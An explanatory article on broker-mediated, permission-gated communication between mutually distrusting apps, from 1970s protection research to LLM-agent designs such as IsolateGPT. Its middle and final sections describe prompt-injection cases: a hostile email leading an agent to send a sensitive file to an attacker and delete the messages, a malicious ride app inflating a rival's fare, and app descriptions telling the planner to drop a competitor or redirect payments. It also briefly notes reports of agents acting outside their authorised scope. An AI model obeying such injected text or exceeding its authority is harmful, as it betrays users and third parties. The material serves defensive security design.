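# Brokered, permission-gated communication between apps that do not trust each other, and its use in LLM agents

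## Why apps that do not trust each other need an intermediary

Brokered, permission-gated communication lets software components from different suppliers work together when they have no reason to trust each other. The components send every request through a trusted intermediary, the broker, instead of directly to each other. Each request must follow an agreed format and have the permission of the user whose data is at stake. Operating systems and web browsers have long used versions of this arrangement. More recently, researchers have tried to apply it to LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, carries out a task for a user by calling other software.

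Much of that other software comes from third parties. Each such component, called an app here, has a description in ordinary prose of what it does, an interface through which the agent sends it data and receives results, and the code behind the interface. Vendors also call apps tools, plugins, extensions or servers. A user who installs an email app, a cloud-drive app and two ride apps may have connected software from four developers to the same agent, and some of those developers may be competitors.

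### How an agent uses apps

Before proposing a brokered design, *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents worked at the time. Such an agent loads its apps' descriptions and interface details, along with its conversation with the user, into the model's context, the text that the model processes each time it produces output. The model uses this context to generate a plan, then calls an app with the data the plan requires. The result goes back into the context, where the model can use it for the next call. The planner is the model, or the particular model call, that selects the apps and their order.

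*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes the same loop in agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to apps. The agent collects descriptions of the available functions, invokes one with parameters and takes in the result, which can set off further planning. An app's output therefore forms part of the input to the agent's next decision.

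In a conventional program, a programmer decides in advance which steps run and in what order (the control flow) and which data reach each step (the data flow). An LLM agent works out both at run time from the text in its context, some of which comes from apps. This allows prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as data. The model receives a single sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the user's instructions from a developer's description or the body of an email.

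### Two examples

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague and attach annual_report.pdf from a cloud drive. The email app and the drive app are both in the model's context, so the model can fetch the file from one and pass it to the other. Suppose also that a message in the user's inbox contains instructions addressed to the model. When the email app returns that message, the instructions enter the same context as the drive app's interface. Wu and colleagues staged this attack with GPT-4 and ready-made Gmail and Google Drive apps. Although neither app's developer had done anything wrong, the unprotected agent sent a sensitive document to the attacker, then deleted both the incoming and the outgoing message.

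In the other example, the user has two ride apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, and wants the cheaper ride. QuickRide is malicious and includes an instruction for the model to add $10 to any fare MetroHail quotes. In Wu and colleagues' test, the unprotected agent followed this instruction, so it compared fares using a false price for MetroHail even though MetroHail had returned the true one. No data leaked, but QuickRide had changed what another company's app appeared to offer. Unlike the email and drive apps, the ride apps need nothing from each other, and only the step that compares the fares needs both results.

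Wu and colleagues built these cases for the test and ran them on one model, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against a given model. A better-trained model may ignore more of the hostile instructions, but it still has to process them together with the rest of its input.

These problems can also occur without an attacker. Wu and colleagues wrote a travel app whose description vaguely requested any personal information on record, and the unprotected agent passed it details of the heart surgery, hypertension and asthma that the user had mentioned to a medical-appointment app. They also installed a fiction-writing app, which instructed the model to be imaginative, with a symptom checker, which instructed it to be factual. When asked about fatigue and persistent pain, the agent replied with a mixture of story and diagnosis.

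### Mutual suspicion

The problem predates language models. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT were developing the "computer utility", a large shared machine on which many customers would run programs and store data. Schroeder (1972), in *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, asked how two customers' programs could work together on one computation while staying safe from each other. He imagined a consulting firm that sells the use of its model of metropolitan traffic demand, which was expensive to build. A planning board wants to run the model on expressway routes it has not yet made public. The firm wants to keep its algorithms and survey data secret and to record each use for billing, while the board wants to keep its routes and cost figures from leaking early.

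This is mutual distrust: each of two cooperating components needs protection from the other. It is harder to handle than the case of a user who distrusts a borrowed program, where only the user needs protection. The email app and the drive app are in the same position as the firm and the board. The drive holds documents that the email app should not read, and the email app can send messages in the user's name, which nothing in a stored document should be able to trigger.

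Schroeder started from the protected subsystem, a bundle of programs and data that outsiders can enter only at chosen points. Complete isolation would prevent subsystems from cooperating, because two programs with no access in common cannot pass anything to each other. One remedy was to let a program call only programs that already had all of its access rights and more, but this left the caller with no protection from the program it called. Schroeder instead designed a processor that detects a call from one subsystem to another, gives the called subsystem access to the data passed with that call, and withdraws the access on return. Because the processor grants the access, neither subsystem has to open the rest of its programs and data to the other.

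He acknowledged that his design cannot establish that the firm's model computes what the firm advertises. It also cannot stop the firm's subsystem from storing the board's inputs and disclosing them later. He thought this problem very difficult to solve by technical means alone and left it to program certification and the law. The firm's subsystem can still influence the board's, but only through the values of the answers it returns. A false traffic figure can spoil a plan, but it does not ordinarily redirect the program that reads it. A prose answer can redirect an LLM agent, however, because it can contain an instruction.

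### The check in the middle

The security of such a scheme depends on the intermediary. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, centres on the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device with a list of authorised kinds of access. For apps to rely on a mechanism that implements it, the mechanism must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

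Anderson checked a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while acting for a user. If the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

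Anderson reasoned that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. Later writers call this apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. If a language model decides which messages may pass between apps, the model is part of the trusted computing base, but nobody can yet analyse such a model as completely as Anderson required.

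*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew eight design principles from experience and offered them more as warnings than as rules. A broker exists to satisfy one of them, complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. An agent with one shared context lacks this, because once the model has processed text from QuickRide and MetroHail together, nobody can say with confidence which of them produced a given call.

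Two more of the principles are reasons to avoid a shared context. Least privilege means that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Least common mechanism means that users should share as little machinery as possible, because anything they share, especially variables, can carry information from one to another. An unprotected agent's context is in effect a widely shared variable.

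The principles also apply to how a broker asks for permission. A consent prompt asks the user before a particular exchange or action, while a standing permission stores the user's decision for the broker to reuse. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check, since authority can change in the meantime. They also wanted protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly, which is unlikely if the broker asks at every step. Designers therefore have to choose how often the broker asks, trading ease of use against the risk of relying on an outdated decision.

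Saltzer and Schroeder described a more ambitious aim than controlling access, and called it putting strings on information. For example, a taxpayer who gives income figures to an adviser may want to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few systems of the time attempted this. One that did, ADEPT, labelled each output file with the highest security classification among its inputs. The approach is now called information-flow control. The system labels data by secrecy or trustworthiness and uses the labels to decide which flows to block.

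### The confused deputy

A monitor that checks every request can still let a harmful one through if the request comes from a program that has the necessary authority but uses it for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story of this kind from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted it to record statistics on which language features customers used in a file named STAT in the same directory, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive optional debugging output. SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file named BILL, and a customer who had learned that name gave it as the file for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because of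 the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The system's checks all ran, and they allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. They did not consider that the customer lacked that right. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who started it and the licence, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use for which file. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing the program's authority. The licence is an example of what later writers call ambient authority, because it applied to any request simply because the compiler made it.

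Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none of them adequate. The compiler could refuse names in SYSX, but its code was written before that directory name existed, and some users might have legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but that would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

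An agent with access to a mailbox and a drive is the same kind of deputy. The sender of a hostile email has no right to the user's documents, but the agent does, so if the email gets the agent to request them, the request passes the drive's permission check. Shi and colleagues give the example of permission to read email, which lets an agent summarise meeting notes but also extract password-reset links. An agent is also easier to misdirect than the compiler was, because any text in its context might do it, whereas a customer could misdirect the compiler through only one parameter.

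Shi and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no procedure can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate a fixed set of permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and performs a forbidden deletion if and only if that program eventually stops. A procedure that could predict violations for every agent could then also determine whether any given program stops, which no general procedure can do. The argument holds for idealised agents with unlimited memory, but a monitor does not have to predict violations, because it can refuse the deletion when the request arrives. The harder problem is a request that the rules allow, as in Hardy's case.

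### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. Schroeder's thesis describes it as the name of an object paired with the operations that the holder may perform on it. Under this scheme, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would submit the job with a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over. Because each capability both identifies a file and proves the right to write to it, the compiler would not need to check file names and could not confuse the customer's authority with its own.

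The alternative is an access control list, which records who may use each object. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a guard at a door who either checks each person's name against a list or admits anyone with a matching ticket. The owner authorises someone by adding their name to the list or, in a ticket system, by giving them a ticket.

Lists make it clear who is accountable for an access, but the system has to search them each time. Tickets are quick to check, but the system has to prevent forgery and control how holders pass them on, and the guard cannot tell how a holder got one. Hardy, whose employer built a capability system, held that capabilities must be the foundation of an operating system, and he left showing that access lists do not solve the compiler problem as an exercise for the reader. Saltzer and Schroeder were less partisan, observing that most real systems use both, with a list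 at the level where people make decisions and temporary tickets for the underlying machinery.

The mixture suits the email example. If the drive only checks that the email app is on its list, the email app can ask for any document, and the agent is back in the compiler's position. If instead the user picks annual_report.pdf and the broker issues a ticket to read only that file, a hostile email can still name another document, but naming it does not give access to it. The ticket does not protect against hostile text in the report or limit what the email app does with the file after receiving it.

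### What is different about LLM agents

Browsers and phone operating systems eventually isolated sites and apps from one another and provided defined channels between them. Wu and colleagues, whose IsolateGPT puts a broker between an agent's apps, argue that LLM agents ran everything in one shared space, as those platforms did early on. They also give two reasons why the older designs must be adapted for agents.

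One is that developers describe apps in prose and the apps exchange prose. Schroeder could assume that a calling program and a called program agreed on the number, kind and order of the data they passed, an agreement that a machine can check. A broker for agents can similarly impose a message format that declares the fields and data types of each request and reply. This helps a lot with the ride apps, because a fare can be a number and a currency code. A reply with a sentence in either field fails the check, although a false number still passes. Email is harder because subject lines and message bodies need free-text fields, and a format check cannot exclude instructions from them. Prose is also imprecise even when everyone is honest, as the travel app's request for personal information showed.

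Apps in an agent also interact constantly while the user does nothing. A person who attaches a file by hand opens the drive, finds the file and adds it to the message, and each of those acts is evidence of what that person wants. With an agent, the user types one sentence and the model derives the remaining steps. The broker then has to look for evidence in that sentence, in a standing permission, or in a consent prompt that interrupts the work the user hoped to hand over. Isolating the apps completely would not work, because an app in an agent often needs to call functions that other apps offer and to use earlier conversations and data that the user provided elsewhere.

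## Isolating the apps and passing one request between them

IsolateGPT lets apps call each other and use data from a user's earlier conversations, but only through a broker. Wu and colleagues first posted the design as SecGPT in March 2024 and presented the finished version at NDSS, a computer-security conference, in February 2025.

Wu and colleagues explained their design as one change followed by fixes for the problems it causes. They gave each app its own context, so that text from the drive app never sits beside text from the email app. They then added a planner to decide which app gets the user's request. Isolated apps cannot work together, so they also added components without a language model to carry messages between them. Those messages may still hold hostile instructions, so the user can inspect them.

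### The hub

The broker is called the hub, and each app runs in its own compartment, called a spoke. The hub consists of an operator, a planner and a memory.

The operator is an ordinary program that follows a fixed sequence of steps. It takes the user's query, gets a plan from the planner and fetches from the memory the data the chosen app will need. It then starts the app's spoke, or wakes it if it already exists, and, with the user's permission, hands over the query and data.

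The planner is a language model. It reads the query, the earlier conversation and a list of apps with their descriptions, and decides whether the query needs an app. If it does, the planner names a primary app, any secondary apps that might assist it, and the dependencies between them. For the email with the attached report, the email app is primary and depends on a secondary app, the drive app, for the file. When several apps could do the main job, the operator asks the user to pick one.

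The memory records everything the user has exchanged with the system, across all apps. A model condenses this record into summaries and into pairs such as a name and a date of birth, and the hub uses both for later queries. The hub therefore has more information about the user than any single app does.

*Secgpt*, a version of the design for the LlamaIndex programming framework, implements the hub's routine in a few lines of code. For each query, the program reads the memory, stores the query, generates a plan, has the operator run the plan and stores the response. A stored response can contain text from an untrusted app, and that text can reach the planner with the next query.

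### The spokes

A spoke also has an operator and a memory, and a model that serves only its app. This model receives the query, the data from the hub, the app's earlier conversations with the user and a list of functions that other apps could perform. It makes its own step-by-step plan and carries it out. Different spokes can use the same underlying model. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout their tests, so the spokes' models differed only in their context, but a developer could also supply a model trained for the app's purpose.

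If the spoke lacks some data, its operator requests it from the hub. The hub either shows the user what it has on record and requests permission to share it, or prompts the user to supply it. When the travel app vaguely requested personal information, the hub in IsolateGPT still tried to share the medical details. The user refused, and the app then requested the specific details it was missing. Isolation did not correct the model's misjudgement, but the permission request let the user see it before the data was shared.

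Separating the symptom checker from the fiction-writing app was enough on its own. The hub sent the question about fatigue to the symptom checker's spoke, whose context did not include the instruction to be imaginative.

"Vanilla" spokes, which contain no app, answer general questions and combine results from apps that do not depend on each other. Wu and colleagues also allow for a private mode, in which a spoke starts without the user's history.

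### Why the operators contain no model

The operators are programs that check whether a message has the required fields and data types, then pass it on without interpreting any natural language in it. A sentence that would redirect a language model therefore can't redirect an operator. A hostile email might well redirect a spoke's model, but that model has no direct connection to other spokes or to the hub. It has to give its request to the spoke's operator, which exchanges messages only with the hub's operator.

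This gives the messages between apps something close to Anderson's reference monitor. The whole prototype is about 6,000 lines of code, mostly Python, far less to examine than the operating system Anderson assessed. That comparison somewhat understates the code to examine, because IsolateGPT also relies on a programming framework, a database and Linux. The hub's planner is a language model, so it does not meet Anderson's standard at all, yet it decides which app to start, and the hub uses its plan to judge whether a later request looks suspicious.

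### Confining the code

Separate contexts keep one app's text away from another app's model, but they don't stop an app's code from reading another app's files or memory directly. IsolateGPT therefore runs the hub and every spoke as separate operating system processes. Google's Chrome browser uses the same technique to keep websites apart.

Two Linux facilities isolate the apps further. Seccomp limits which system calls a process may make, meaning its requests to the operating system for services such as reading a file. For example, a spoke can exit and can read and write through the channels it needs. Setrlimit caps the processor time and memory a process may use and the size of the files it may create.

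The hub also limits each app's network requests to its own root domain, the part of a web address that an organisation registers. If QuickRide's address were quickride.com, its app could contact api.quickride.com but not a rival's server or an address an attacker had put in an email. The restriction cannot stop QuickRide from collecting data on its own servers, so the user's permission also governs what an app sends out.

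A known weakness of process isolation is that all the processes share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let a hostile app escape its isolation. NVIDIA advises agent developers to run the sandbox in a virtual machine with a separate kernel. That would isolate a spoke more strongly without changing the protocol.

Agents that operate a web browser can instead be restricted at the network level. *ceLLMate*, which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews alongside IsolateGPT, filters the agent's network requests and ignores its clicks and keystrokes. Any action that changes something on a website must eventually reach the site as a network request, so this filter can miss fewer actions than one that tries to interpret each click, though it applies only to effects that travel over the network.

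A sandbox of any kind protects only if every relevant action passes through it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents and found that one of them, IronClaw, sandboxes tools it calls directly but not tools it reaches through a Model Context Protocol server.

### Six messages for one attachment

Suppose the user asks IsolateGPT to email John Doe and attach annual_report.pdf from the cloud drive. The hub's planner chooses the email app, and the hub gives the email spoke the query and the data it needs. The spoke's model determines that it cannot fetch the file itself, checks the list of available functions, and signals to its operator that it needs file retrieval. The inter-spoke communication protocol then handles the request.

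1. The email spoke's operator asks the hub for the functionality. Its message contains a session identifier and the name of the function. This is the first point that requires the user's consent.
2. The hub finds an app that offers the function, here the drive app. It returns a session identifier for the drive spoke, the format of a valid request and the format of the reply to expect. If several apps would do, or the user has to install one, the hub asks the user to decide.
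3. The email spoke's model helps to fill in the request, giving annual_report.pdf as the file. The operator sends the hub the identifier, the function and the completed request. The user's consent is required again.
4. The hub relays the request to the drive spoke. The operator there checks the format before the drive spoke's model sees the content.
5. The drive spoke's model uses the app to retrieve the file. Its operator checks the format of the reply and sends it to the hub with the identifier. This is the third consent point.
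6. The hub relays the reply to the email spoke, whose operator checks the format once more and passes the content to the model.

Wu and colleagues put the consent points at steps 1, 3 and 5 in their diagram of the protocol, but at the relays in steps 4 and 6 in their written account. These agree if the hub holds each message on arrival and asks the user before passing it on. For step 1, however, they write only about the choice or installation of an app, so anyone building from the paper has to decide what to ask the user there.

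The email has still not been sent at the end of step 6. IsolateGPT treats sending an email as irreversible and requires separate consent for it. The user could be asked five questions about one attachment, including the initial request for permission to give the email spoke its data. The user can avoid some of these questions by granting standing permissions, and the operators drop malformed messages without asking the user.

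### What the identifiers do

The hub assigns temporary session identifiers. An app cannot fake a collaboration, for example by replying to a request that nobody made, because the hub would have no record of a matching exchange.

The identifiers also hide which app is on the other side. The email spoke learns that some other spoke can retrieve files, but not which company's drive app it is or what else that app can do. The list of functions covers what apps in the stores offer in general, so it does not reveal which of them the user has installed. Otherwise, an app could use the set of installed apps as a fingerprint to recognise the user.

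An identifier resembles one of Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets, but it stands for the drive spoke rather than for annual_report.pdf. A spoke that holds it can put any file name in the request at step 3, and the protocol leaves it to the user to notice a wrong one.

To help the user, the hub compares each requested function with its own plan. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks only for a summary of the latest email. The plan has one step, searching the mailbox. But the email contains instructions, and the email app's model follows them and requests a file from the user's drive that contains their social security number. The plan doesn't include using the drive, so the consent prompt includes a warning.

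The check is weaker when the task does involve the drive. If a hostile email redirected the spoke while the user was trying to attach the annual report, the requested function would still match the plan. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the check compares the function and the apps involved, so a request for tax_return.pdf might well arrive without a warning. The user would have to notice the wrong file name, either at step 3 or when the file came back.

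### Two apps that should never meet

The planner finds that neither ride app depends on the other, so the hub does not let them exchange anything. A vanilla spoke requests a fare from each and compares the two. QuickRide's instruction to inflate MetroHail's fare stays in QuickRide's spoke, where there is no MetroHail fare to change. In the test, both fares arrived unaltered.

In *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, Miller reports that Umar Iqbal, one of IsolateGPT's designers, told her that malicious instructions from a problem app cannot cross the isolated boundaries. That is right for a fare that the format restricts to a number, but too strong for a reply with a free-text field, because the vanilla spoke's model reads both replies in one context. In the IsolateGPT paper, however, users screen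 the messages because there is no foolproof way to detect malicious instructions automatically.

### What the design takes on trust

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish a malicious app in the app store, trick a user into installing one from elsewhere, or plant hostile content where a benign app will process it. The design trusts no app and no content that an app handles.

Wu and colleagues trust the language model and the system that hosts it, assuming that neither is compromised or malicious. They still expect the model to be susceptible to prompt injection and to misinterpret ambiguous language.

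Wu and colleagues also assume that someone reviews each app's functions and message formats before the app enters the store. The hub's warnings also depend on vetting the descriptions that the planner reads and the data in the hub's memory. Wu and colleagues consider the warnings reasonably reliable because the planner makes its assessment before any app starts work, using inputs that an attacker should not control.

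This is hard to reconcile with the attacker they describe. An app a user installs from outside the store has not gone through the store's review, so its description and message formats may not be what the planner and the operators expect. An implementer would have to refuse such apps, arrange a separate review for them, or keep their descriptions away from the planner. The memory poses a similar problem, since much of it comes from conversations in which apps took part.

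IsolateGPT's design does not cover two kinds of attack. The first happens within a single app. If a hostile email takes over the email app's model, IsolateGPT tries to stop the damage from reaching the drive, but it does not prevent the takeover. The compromised app might give the user a false account of the inbox, and because a spoke keeps its memory between tasks, the false account could affect later ones. The second uses side channels, which are indirect clues in an exchange. An app might infer from them which app it is communicating with, despite the temporary identifiers.

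### Whether to trust the model

It was common in 2024 to assume that the model was loyal, but in 2026 AI developers reported cases of their own agents acting outside their authorised scope.

Pirch and colleagues make the opposite assumption and treat the model as completely untrusted. They compare an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to the user, who may fall for a phishing message or install malware. The software around the model corresponds to the kernel, which has to keep the system secure whatever the user does. They are concerned with a model that an attacker has manipulated, not one with aims of its own, but a protection that holds for any output of the model works in both cases.

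Only part of IsolateGPT meets this standard. The process limits, the restriction to one root domain, the format checks and the rule that the hub must have the user's permission all work the same way whatever the model produces. The choice of app, the choice of data to offer it and the warning in the consent prompt depend on the hub's planner. A misbehaving planner could include a harmful exchange in its plan, and the request would then look expected to the user. If the same model also runs in the spokes, as it did in the tests, a single fault could affect both sides of an exchange.

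This is a reason to drop the blanket assumption, but not the architecture. A system built on the design today should treat the hub's verdict as advice that may be wrong, and show the user the actual request, including the file name and the recipient. It should also enforce as many limits as possible in code that no model can change.

### Other places to draw the boundary

IsolateGPT builds one compartment per app. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on isolation published up to June 2026 and offers a way to compare the alternatives. It distinguishes five interfaces at which isolation can fail: between user and agent, agent and tool, the agent's decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment.

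Each interface i has a contract Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), which sets the trust, authority, capability and state that a transfer across it may carry. A transfer violates isolation only if it carries more than the contract allows, as when an email, which should count as an observation, is given the authority of an instruction. Jing and colleagues classify an attack by the first interface it violates and treat everything afterwards as propagation. They concede that deciding which violation came first takes judgement.

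Under this scheme, the hostile email first breaks the interface between the system and its environment, when the email app's model obeys it. The failure then propagates through the request to the drive. IsolateGPT does not prevent the first break but tries to contain the propagation. In the QuickRide case, the first break is between agent and tool, and IsolateGPT acts where the failure starts, because QuickRide's text never enters MetroHail's context.

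The five interfaces do not determine how much a compartment should contain or how long it should last. An app's compartment can last as long as the app stays installed, and it accumulates memory throughout. Several designs instead create a compartment for each task.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a design called AgentSandbox. A persistent agent holds the user's profile, and a short-lived agent carries out a single task with only the data it needs. A firewall checks the short-lived agent's interactions with outside services, and a filter checks its result before the persistent agent receives it. The short-lived agent, which may have read something hostile, ends when the task does. However, a task involving both email and drive could put both apps in the same short-lived agent, which is a drawback if the apps don't trust each other.

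Before an agent talks to an outside party, AirGapAgent also gives it only the data its task requires. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey that discusses it alongside IsolateGPT, the design assumes that the outside party is curious but honest and does not attempt prompt injection. AirGapAgent addresses how much the other side learns, while IsolateGPT mainly addresses what the other side can cause to happen.

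*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that bases an agent's authority on both the task and the origin of each piece of information. IntentCap issues a temporary grant of authority for the current task, which it assembles from the user's intent, the workflow's instructions, the tools' declared interfaces and the agent's runtime environment. Each source can fill in only its own fields of the grant. The grant can narrow what the user has authorised but never widen it.

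In the attachment example, a rule of this kind could require the file name and recipient to come from the user's own request, so that text in an email could not supply either. This would limit the permission to one particular file, which IsolateGPT's identifiers do not do. Zheng and colleagues report that IntentCap blocked the violations they tested without rejecting harmless actions. However, the scheme depends on the user's request being specific enough to fill the fields, and a request such as "attach the latest report" does not name a file.

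*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses even smaller compartments, giving each tool call its own worker agent with a separate context. The worker's answer goes to an ordinary program, which extracts only the values that fit a format declared beforehand. The main agent receives these values and never sees what the tool returned.

Their measurements show why hostile text should not stay in an agent's context. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. On tasks with four steps, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. Text that arrives early remains in the context and can influence the agent at every later step. With separate contexts but none of the system's other defences, 2.19% of attacks succeeded overall.

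Wen and colleagues address the attack that IsolateGPT leaves out of scope, in which an email takes over the email app. But they focus on hostile text in tool outputs, not on hostile apps. A malicious developer can also write the tool's description, which an agent normally reads before calling any tool.

An agent can also be divided by what it can do. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) recommends that the agent that reads untrusted content not have dangerous tools, such as those that send, post or delete. In its tests, splitting the agent in two cut the attack success rate by a factor of 323, and requiring the reading agent to report to the second in a structured format cut it to zero. Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the reading agent's summaries, but the format kept the second agent from acting on it. An attack that hid a usable instruction in one of the structured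 fields could weaken this defence.

IsolateGPT is vulnerable on this point because an email app both reads mail from strangers and sends mail in the user's name. Isolating the app does not separate these two functions, so the consent required before sending is the only safeguard against a hostile message causing the app to send mail.

A boundary can also enclose one user's data, a whole task or the entire agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, which keeps each user's context, memory and tool responses separate, as any multi-user service must. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes coding agents similar to OpenAI's Codex that run each task in its own cloud sandbox with a separate copy of the files. In the configurations that Anthropic documents for its coding agent, Claude Code, the entire agent runs inside the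 sandbox. Such a boundary protects the computer from the agent, but not one app from another if both put their text into the same context inside it.

Many agents in use have no division within the context. Pirch and colleagues examined four and found no division in any of them. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports the same of ChatGPT, where third-party apps share one context with the user and with each other.

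These boundaries can be nested, and probably should be for apps from competing developers. MetroHail and QuickRide are separate parties whatever the task, so each needs its own compartment, with a broker between them. Inside the email app's compartment, a fresh worker could read each message and return only a few typed fields to a component that can send email. But each extra layer adds model calls, and each new boundary needs its own agreed message format.

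## Choosing which app receives a request

When an app in IsolateGPT requests file retrieval, the hub has to match that function name to a particular app. If it picks an app that only claims to retrieve files, the later format checks and consent prompts will apply to an exchange with the wrong app. This problem arose on Android phones and in web browsers before it did in LLM agents, and researchers measured how often developers got it wrong.

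### Android intents

Android runs each app in its own process and assumes that apps do not trust each other, but it lets them exchange messages called intents. *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011) examined how this worked at the time. An explicit intent names the receiving app. An implicit intent names only an operation, and Android looks for an app that claims to support it. For example, when a user taps a street address, a contacts app can send it to Google Maps by name or to any app that claims to show maps. An implicit intent still works if the user switches to another map app, which is also why a broker for agents routes requests by function.

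An app claims an operation by declaring an intent filter, a list of the actions, data types and categories it accepts. A filter matches an intent if it lists everything in the intent, even if it also lists other values. Android did not check whether an app was suited to the operations it claimed, so a malicious app could list every possible value and receive every unprotected broadcast on the phone.

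When several apps matched a request to open a screen, Android asked the user to choose one unless they had already set a default. If the request was to start a background service, Android picked one of the matching apps at random without showing the user.

Suppose a charity's app has a "Donate Here" button that uses an implicit intent to open a payment screen. A malicious app that receives the intent can show a copy of the screen and collect the donor's payment details. Android's interface did not identify the running app, so the copy could be convincing. Asking the user to choose an app helped only if the right choice was obvious. An attacker could give the malicious app a confusing name, or make it useful enough, for example as a browser, that the user would set it as the default.

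In spoofing, the malicious app is the sender. By default, declaring a filter for part of an app opened that part to messages from every other app, and a sender could bypass the filter by addressing the part explicitly. If the receiver acted without checking who had sent the message, any app on the phone could trigger the action.

Chin and colleagues wrote ComDroid, a tool that searches an app's compiled code for both weaknesses, and ran it on 100 popular apps. It issued 1,414 warnings. In 97 of the apps, at least one request to open a screen was exposed to interception, although on average developers had left only 27.7% of such requests exposed. A warning does not prove that an attack would work, since developers expose some functions on purpose, so the researchers checked 20 apps by hand. They found 34 exploitable vulnerabilities in 12 of them.

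They blamed much of this on Android using the same kind of message within an app and between apps, which made it easy to expose an internal function by accident. *Improving the Security* (2013) tested changes they had suggested. Stricter rules for when part of an app becomes public broke some functions in a sample of existing apps. A new broker can start with the stricter rules, before any apps depend on looser ones.

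### Messages between web pages

Browsers isolate web content by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host and port. The postMessage function is an exception that lets a script send a string to a window from another origin. The browser attaches the sender's true origin to each message, but the receiving script has to check it.

*The Postman Always Rings Twice* (Son and Shmatikov, 2013) examined the front pages of the 10,000 most popular websites and found 136 distinct receiving scripts on 2,245 hosts. Of these, 65 scripts, used on 1,585 hosts, did not check a message's origin, and another 14 made a check that an attacker could bypass. These flaws created an exploitable vulnerability on 84 hosts.

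One faulty check was in a script from jumptime.com that other sites embedded in their pages. The script tested whether the sender's address ended in "jumptime.com", so it also accepted messages from eviljumptime.com. It then ran whatever the message pointed to, so Son and Shmatikov could replace the front page of people.com with their own content.

Some of the checks were missing because a company whose content appears on hundreds of sites has no single origin to test for. Even a correct check can be too coarse. A script from an outside company runs under the origin of the page that includes it, so the receiver can tell which page a message came from but not which company's script sent it.

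Senders can make a similar mistake. A sender using postMessage can restrict which origin may receive a message, and may leak the contents if it doesn't.

Both platforms show that someone has to identify the sender and receiver of every message, and that thousands of separate developers won't do so reliably. A broker can do it once for all of them. The broker has to identify each app individually, because an identity shared by several apps, such as "something running inside this agent", repeats the browser's problem. The apps don't need to know each other's names as long as the broker knows them and enforces the result.

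### Descriptions written by competitors

Even after two apps have been correctly identified, the system still has to choose which one should get a request. In an LLM agent, the planner usually chooses by reading descriptions written by the apps' developers. With an Android intent filter, developers could make false claims only about their own app, but in a prose description they can also give the planner an instruction about a competitor.

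In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) used this against IsolateGPT, again with the ride apps MetroHail and QuickRide. The user asked for the fare from Main Street to Elm Avenue. Both apps were described as fare calculators, but QuickRide's description also included an instruction for the planner to leave MetroHail out of any plan for such a request. The planner followed it, so the user got QuickRide's fare with no indication that MetroHail had been available.

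Keeping the apps in separate compartments did not prevent the attack, because the planner has to read both descriptions to compare them. Once MetroHail was left off the planner's list, it could not be brought back later, because in Li and colleagues' account of IsolateGPT, only apps on that list may run for the query. Li and colleagues demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it succeeds.

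Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the app descriptions, so the attack violates their assumption but doesn't break a guarantee they gave. Li and colleagues don't make this assumption, and they let the attacker control an installed app's description, interface and code.

Models differ greatly in how readily they follow such text. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) tested descriptions of payment services on Coralos, a platform where agents find and pay for services. The hostile descriptions included an instruction to send payments to the attacker's address, presented as a compliance rule. This attack changes where the money goes rather than which service the agent selects, but it relies on the same unverified text.

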